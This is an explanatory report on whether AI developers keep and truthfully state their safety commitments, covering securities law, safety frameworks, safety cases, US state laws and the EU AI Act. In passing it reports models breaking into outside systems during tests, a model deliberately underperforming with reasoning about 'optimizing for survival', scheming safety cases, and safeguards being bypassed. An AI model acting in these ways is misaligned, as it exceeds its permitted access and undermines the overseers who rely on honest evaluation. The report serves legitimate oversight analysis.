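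Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows Anthropic closely, thinks the company's S-1 filing understates both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will take the other steps in the "Pacing the Frontier" proposal only if the rest of the industry does too. Because that second promise depends on competitors, it is hard to break and therefore hard to enforce.

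Elsewhere, Anthropic's safety commitments are more detailed but still qualified. It lists its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main document on dangerous capabilities, among its voluntary commitments. It also describes its safety roadmap as "subject to change", although it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. An investor could hardly claim that Anthropic promised to keep the goals the same. But Anthropic also commits to reporting whether it meets them, and a false report of success would be a false statement of fact.

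**Can a warning be misleading?** A warning protects a company less if the event it describes as possible has already happened. The appeals court that covers California took this view in a 2023 case against Facebook, which had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data but did not say that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The court in the Yum case had taken the opposite view. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without settling the disagreement.

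Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, Mills reported, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Under *Omnicare*'s reasoning, investors may assume that a company that says it found no such evidence has looked for it properly.

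The standard for a prospectus is also stricter than Rule 10b-5. Under section 11, people who bought shares issued through the offering can sue the company over a material misstatement without proving that it was careless or knew the statement was false, so honest belief is no defence, much as under the NRC's accuracy rule. Congress gave companies some protection for predictions that come with meaningful warnings, but not in initial public offerings, so Anthropic would have to rely on a similar doctrine that judges developed. These rules may help explain why Anthropic promised so little about safety in its prospectus, even though it often talks about the subject.

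### Five statements compared

Suppose a developer tests a model on 3 March 2026 by sending it 1,000 dangerous requests, and the model refuses 960. Outside experts then report serious weaknesses, and the developer's safety team unanimously advises against release. Managers release the model anyway and privately decide to skip outside testing of the next one. The developer sells subscriptions and has publicly traded shares.

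The table shows whether each of five public statements would be actionable, meaning it could support a lawsuit or enforcement action. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would also have to prove the other elements of their claim, such as loss.

| Statement | Actionable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is our priority." | Probably not | It is puffery by itself. The answer could change if the company used it alongside false safety figures, as Massey's investors alleged. |
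| "Outside experts will test every model we release." | Yes | A company may change its plans, but this one had already decided not to do what it promised. |
| "We believe this model is safe to release." | Probably | Even if managers sincerely believed it, they left out that their own safety team had unanimously disagreed. |
| "Outside experts tested this model before release." | Yes | It is literally true but a half-truth, because it suggests that the experts found nothing seriously wrong. |
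| "On 3 March 2026, our model refused 996 of 1,000 dangerous requests." | Yes, most clearly | The test record shows 960 refusals. The model complied with 40 dangerous requests, ten times as many as the company claimed. |

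## What safety claims do AI developers publish, and how often do they keep to them?

Large AI developers publish three main kinds of safety document: safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports. Developers and outside researchers also call a few texts safety cases. Some laws now require parts of this material, but developers began publishing it voluntarily.

**Safety frameworks** set out in advance which dangerous abilities a developer will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, identifies levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards.

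Anyone checking whether a developer kept a promise in its framework needs to know which version was in force at the time. Anthropic (2026) logged a complete rewrite of its framework in February and three revisions by the end of May. Another version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July.

**System cards** accompany individual models and describe their tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model's system card covers dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity skills and alignment (how far the model's behaviour matches what its developer intended).

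**Risk reports** are the closest of the three to a safety case, because the developer reaches an overall conclusion and argues for it. Anthropic published its first in February 2026, estimating how much catastrophic risk its models posed given their abilities and the company's safeguards. Google DeepMind publishes narrower reports on single models. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, it called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain".

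### The proposal to borrow safety cases from engineering

In 2024 two groups of researchers, led by Joshua Clymer and Marie Buhl, proposed that AI developers write safety cases like those in nuclear power and aviation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made the idea part of its research programme and helped to draft sample arguments. Most of these arguments take one of three forms:

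- **Inability:** the system is not capable of causing the harm.
- **Control:** the system might be capable of it, but safeguards would prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm but would not try to.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to write software. The system's developer might argue that the system is not skilled enough to steal money, that reviewers would catch any attempt, or that the system would never try. The first argument is the simplest, but it fails once the system becomes skilled enough, and the developer must then rely on the other two.

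In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers use safety cases. They object that most AI safety cases are started after the model is finished and amount to saying that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in a test. They also found a sample case with no argument connecting its evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of new cyberattacks.

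One proposed remedy is to build the safety argument from the results of an established hazard analysis method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) takes this approach, using a method that examines how all the parts of a system interact, including filters, monitoring and identity checks.

### One published case, part by part

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerning "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) compared the safety case with the structure of claims, arguments and evidence that engineers use.

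| Part | Google DeepMind's case | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot cause severe harm by scheming | A definition of severe harm, a description of the system and its users, and the conditions under which the claim would expire |
| Argument | A model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and this one lacks at least one of them | Good grounds for thinking that severe harm requires so much stealth |
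| Evidence | The model did poorly in tests of both abilities | Proof that it was not deliberately underperforming, and strong evidence that the results carry over to real use |

The reviewers gave counterexamples to the argument. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of unintended orders, which cost the firm more than $460 million. Both disasters required only privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth.

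The safety case also did not specify what "internal deployment" meant. It could mean use by a small research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A British nuclear inspector would not accept a safety case that did not make clear which plant it covered.

Barrett and colleagues praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and said the argument's gaps reflected the state of the field. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. If it was only research, it would be hard to treat as a promise about how the company operates.

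### Where the evidence is weakest

**Inability.** In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen that answer, so the survey could not show that employees thought the chance was very low.

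Five employees first gave a higher answer, but after following up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), in a version that assumed Anthropic would correct this, agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on METR's own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, an arrangement METR wants to end.

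In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity for the first time, because it could no longer rule that out. Its safety argument therefore depended on safeguards. British government testers found a general way past them in about ten hours. OpenAI still considered the remaining risk acceptable, partly because such methods are hard to find and it would have other chances to catch anyone who used one. It also monitored its own staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal risks.

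Evidence that a model is trustworthy comes largely from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found little deception. But the model sometimes deliberately underperformed, and in some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival".

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 argues in more detail that its models are probably not good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that the company would probably catch dangerous behaviour in time. It acknowledges that several later claims fail if the first is wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. A letter to Anthropic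 from the Office of US Representative Casar notes that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. This is strong evidence against relying on monitoring alone, whatever the models' intentions were.

### Which sentences can an outsider check?

Published safety statements differ in what someone would need in order to check them.

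| Kind of statement | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks | The test records and scoring rules, or the means to repeat the test |
| Conditional promise | If Anthropic releases a "significantly more capable" model, it will publish how this changes its risk analysis | Agreement on whether the condition has occurred, then evidence of the action |
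| Internal practice | OpenAI monitors how its staff use its coding models | Access to company logs, systems or employees |
| Aspiration | OpenAI will "iteratively" fix gaps that testers found | Nothing would settle it without a deadline or a standard |

A test result is hard to interpret without the scoring rules. OpenAI's 80% means that the model passed 12 of 15 scenarios, where one success in 16 attempts was enough to pass. This is a cautious way to measure a dangerous ability, but it shows little about how reliably the model succeeds. Developers can also describe a test incorrectly. Anthropic corrected its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview because it had tested one component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

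When a safety promise depends on a condition, the developer often decides whether that condition has been met. Google DeepMind promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful" new capabilities. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google updated its Deep Think mode in February 2026, and that the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Outsiders can see that jump but cannot make Google treat it as meaningful. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the April 2026 version of the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

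The wording of the condition can also be unclear. OpenAI acknowledged that readers could take its framework to require safeguards for any internal use of a model with high cybersecurity capability. It said it had meant only models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust test for, but this narrower reading is disputed.

The most important sentence in a risk report, that the overall risk is "low" or "very low", is an opinion and not one of these four kinds. Under the *Omnicare* standard, it must be sincere and must not mislead readers about its basis.

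### Scoring developers against their commitments

The study closest to a test of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers promises that companies made in 2023 and 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed. A company earned a point on a question if its own public documents showed that it had done what was asked.

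The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These figures could be too low or too high. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish any. A developer with excellent security might have good reasons to say nothing about it. But the researchers also relied on companies' own accounts, so a false description could earn a point. Their evidence stops at the end of 2024, before several of the current frameworks existed.

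Other studies grade the quality of the promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The highest score was 34%, the lowest was 8% and the median was 18%. Many commitments were too vague for readers to predict what a company would decide. The scores do not measure compliance, so a developer that promises almost nothing would score low even if it kept every promise.

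The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to give developers letter grades. Its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave Anthropic the best grade in every category. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that five large developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. The grades combine many aspects of safety, so they do not measure how often a company does what it says.

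### Known lapses

There is no reliable compliance rate, so the best evidence comes from individual cases. Some are easy to spot because a promised document is missing. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, apparently breaking its commitments to governments. Lateness can be harder to establish. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic published its updated risk analysis later than its policy required, but whether it was late depends on when the model counted as publicly deployed.

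Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In an early example from October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

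A much larger lapse came to light in August 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons, and promised to keep checking that its safeguards were sufficient. For the next eleven months, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging, so the company could not find the problem through its usual reviews.

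Anthropic later used one of its models to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that other problems of this kind were now more likely to exist.

The missing filters departed from Anthropic's stated safeguards. Its February rating of "very low" risk also understated the risk, apparently unintentionally, because the company had not considered the contractor platforms. It has since changed the rating to "low". No outsider could have found this gap by reading the documents. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards, so Anthropic may have more known failures partly because it discloses more.

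## Which AI laws require developers to follow and tell the truth about their safety plans?

California requires large AI developers to follow the safety plans they publish, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those plans. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. The European Union's AI Act deals more with how a developer manages risk and what it tells the regulator than with what it tells the public. None of these laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

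### Who California's SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion calculations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many.

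A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the important duties apply only to large developers.

The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

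- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law therefore does not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice, however much total harm it does. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

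### What a frontier AI framework must contain

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. In it, the developer describes how it approaches:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
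- using outside assessors;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- responding to serious incidents;
- making sure that its own staff carry out these processes; and
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address, but the developer decides what to promise about each. A company could address outside testing by committing to it for every model, or by writing that it uses outside testers when it considers them helpful. ONR can reject a nuclear licensee's safety case as inadequate, but SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power over a framework.

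The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new or substantially modified frontier model. In it, large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. A system card containing this information is enough. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not count as releasing it, so a developer would probably not have to publish a report before letting contractors rate a model's answers on a platform.

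### Changing the plan

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They can change a framework at any time, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model, but the biologists are running late. On 1 June managers delete the promise, and the next day they release the model. They publish the new framework on 30 June, explaining that suitable testers were hard to find. The company would argue that it followed its framework as amended. The attorney general could answer that the company must comply with its *published* framework, so the old promise remained binding until the new version appeared. During those weeks, the company's website also described a practice it had abandoned, which might itself be a misleading statement. The statute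 does not settle which argument is right.

If the company had published the change on 1 June, it would have a much stronger defence. The statute requires a justification but sets no standard for judging it. By contrast, a North Sea operator cannot drop an important safety procedure until the authorities accept the revision.

### Materially false or misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Neither prohibition is limited to advertisements or official filings, so a statement in an interview or blog post could violate either one.

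SB 53's exception covers a statement only if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The law is therefore stricter than the British false-statement offence, which requires recklessness, but more lenient than the American nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.9, which applies even to reasonable mistakes.

For example, a developer might state that filters block dangerous biology questions on all its services when an engineer has accidentally switched them off on one. If staff test the filters every week and the fault began yesterday, the statement was probably reasonable. If nobody has tested them for a year, the developer may have been sincere but would struggle to show good grounds for such a broad claim.

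The developer might be penalized even for a reasonable mistake. If its framework promises working filters on every service, the missing filter departs from the framework as well as making the developer's statement inaccurate or overstated. The duty to comply with the framework has no good-faith exception, so the attorney general could sue over the missing filter without relying on the statement.

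### Incidents and whistleblowers

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definition is narrow. Stolen model weights count only if the theft results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to undermine monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers without deceiving its developer, hurting anyone or causing damage on a catastrophic scale, the developer might have nothing to report.

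Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised annual figures on incidents.

Employees are the people most likely to notice when a developer departs from its safety plan. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. These protections do not cover disclosures to journalists. Other employees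 must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A large developer must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and normally share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. In court, an employee need only show that whistleblowing probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

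### Penalties, and what the drafters removed

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a prohibited statement;
- fails to report an incident; or
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. It is less clear whether private plaintiffs could base a claim under the Unfair Competition Law on a breach. Smaller frontier developers must tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section does not mention them, so they face no civil penalty under SB 53 for breaking that rule.

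For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The statute does not specify how to count violations. If filters are missing for 300 days, a court could find one violation or several hundred, and that count could affect the total penalty more than the $1 million cap does.

The legislature settled the bill's main terms in amendments on 5 September 2025, which the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* summarises. An earlier, tougher version would have required annual independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million in the worst cases. Without the audits, the state has no routine way to learn whether a developer follows its own framework. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

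California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law but kept some of New York's provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

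The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk. As in California, developers must comply with their published framework and publish changes within 30 days, and misleading statements are banned with the same exception. New York's text requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, whereas California's requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York's wording may make it harder to publish a vague framework.

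Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. This period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Under the second trigger, a developer can't avoid reporting by never analysing a worrying event, as companies can under the American nuclear and aviation reporting rules.

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the system. The office can make rules and may consider requiring more disclosure, such as information after an incident. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. This requirement differs from a licence because the statement mainly has to list names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office does not have to find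 the model safe. The penalty for a missing or false filing is $1,000 a day.

For the more serious failures, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private individuals cannot sue under the act, and it contains no whistleblower protections like California's.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act includes the audits that California dropped. It takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

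Large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reports that the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and must assess whether the developer substantially complied. An auditor with access to logs could find a missing filter that readers of the public framework would not notice. But the auditor checks the company against its own plan, so a company that promises little could pass easily. The maximum penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

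### The European Union's AI Act

The EU sets duties that do not depend on what a developer has promised. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
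- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay; and
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are broad, so the Commission worked with independent experts on a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. A company that signs its safety and security chapter commits to writing and implementing a **safety and security framework**. The framework sets out levels of risk, the safeguards for each level, and the criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The chapter requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

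For each model, the signatory also gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a **model report**, which is close to a safety case. In it, the signatory must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and identify foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Google DeepMind's published argument about scheming did not include such conditions. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale, but the signatory does not have to wait for the AI Office to accept it before selling the model. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

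The code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign it, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. A company outside the code must show in some other way that it meets Article 55. A signatory that departs from its framework weakens its main evidence of compliance, but does not automatically break the AI Act. For example, if it promised to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons and skipped the test, it would have to show how else it assessed that risk.

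The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92, require corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Corrective measures can include restricting a model or withdrawing it from the European market.

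The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that acts intentionally or negligently can be fined for breaching the Act's duties, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure. It can also be fined for failing to answer a formal information request, or for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply.

That last offence concerns what developers tell the regulator. If a developer exaggerates its safeguards in a press release, Article 101 does not punish the exaggeration itself, and a customer would have to rely on general consumer law. A developer that repeats the claim in answer to the Commission risks a fine, which could reach hundreds of millions of euros for a company with turnover above €10 billion.

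The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler found the office very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

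The office has little capacity to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). 高 reports that after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

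### Has federal law displaced the state statutes?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that overrides SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

Members of Congress have proposed overriding state laws several times. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They narrowed the override in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according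 to Capitol Releases. The House referred it to committees the same day they introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

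California and New York have prepared for a federal system. Both let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state rule, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### The objections to compelled disclosure

Developers can also challenge disclosure laws under the US Constitution. The most direct test so far concerns another California statute, AB 2013. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must include, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many items they contain, and whether they include copyrighted or personal information.

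xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. It argued that its choice of data was a trade secret that would lose its value once competitors could read about it, so the state was taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law forced it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow.

California replied that developers could comply with general descriptions without revealing secrets, and that the law required only factual information about a commercial product. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that dataset information could be a trade secret, but xAI had not shown that it used unusual data or cleaned its data unusually, so he could not tell what secret it would lose. He was also unpersuaded by the free-speech claim, and saw nothing in the law to suggest that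 California was trying to influence the output of xAI's models. This was a preliminary ruling on the evidence before him, and a developer with a more specific secret might do better.

The trade-secret objection is weaker against SB 53 because developers may redact what they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) also supports the state's position. The Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's safety data could be property, but that disclosing the data was not a taking if the company had submitted it knowing that the government might disclose it.

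The free-speech objection may be stronger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought the law forced companies to reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to take a position on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. The state could answer that a capability threshold is a fact about how the company runs its business, regardless of its views on the wider debate.

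The ban on misleading statements also creates a risk that the state will punish honest argument, because the ban covers essays and political debate as well as advertising. The good-faith exception reduces this risk. A court could reduce it further by interpreting the ban as applying mainly to factual claims about a developer's own models and safeguards.

### Comparison with nuclear and aviation rules

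| | Nuclear | Aviation | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior approval** | Operators need a licence, and approval for some later changes | Manufacturers need approval of the design, and each aircraft needs a certificate | None; New York requires a filing but does not judge the model's safety | None, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| **Minimum standards** | Detailed rules in the US; risks as low as reasonably practicable in Britain | Detailed, for example that no single failure may be catastrophic | Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards | General duties to assess and mitigate risk, with detail in a voluntary code |
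| **Inspection** | Regulators inspect sites and records | Regulators inspect companies, though in the US manufacturers' employees do some of the work | No routine inspection; Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 | The Commission can demand documents and access to models |
| **Accuracy** | In the US, even an innocent material error is a violation; the British offence requires at least recklessness | US design rules prohibit fraudulent, intentionally false or misleading statements; EU regulators treat falsified evidence as a Level 1 finding | Materially false or misleading statements are violations unless made reasonably and in good faith | Fines for intentionally or negligently misleading the Commission in reply to a formal request |
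| **Penalties** | Up to $372,240 per violation per day in the US; prosecution and unlimited fines in Britain; possible loss of licence | Civil fines and possible loss of certificates; up to 4% of turnover for holders of certificates issued by the EU agency | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million, in New York | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

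## Have AI developers been held liable for overstating safety?

By early December 2026, no court was known to have held a frontier AI developer liable for overstating its models' safety. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, and California, Florida and at least eight other states have sued the company, partly over its safety claims. OpenAI disputes the accusations. The lawsuits are at an early stage and rest mainly on allegations, although OpenAI has admitted some damaging facts in its reports. The nearest precedents are the settlements with Evolv over its weapons scanners and with Pieces over its hospital software. Neither company admitted wrongdoing.

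### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

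The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring these safeguards whenever a model receives the High rating. OpenAI reads it as requiring them only when the model can also work independently for long periods. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

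Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still has to show that the model lacked that ability. It had no robust test, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

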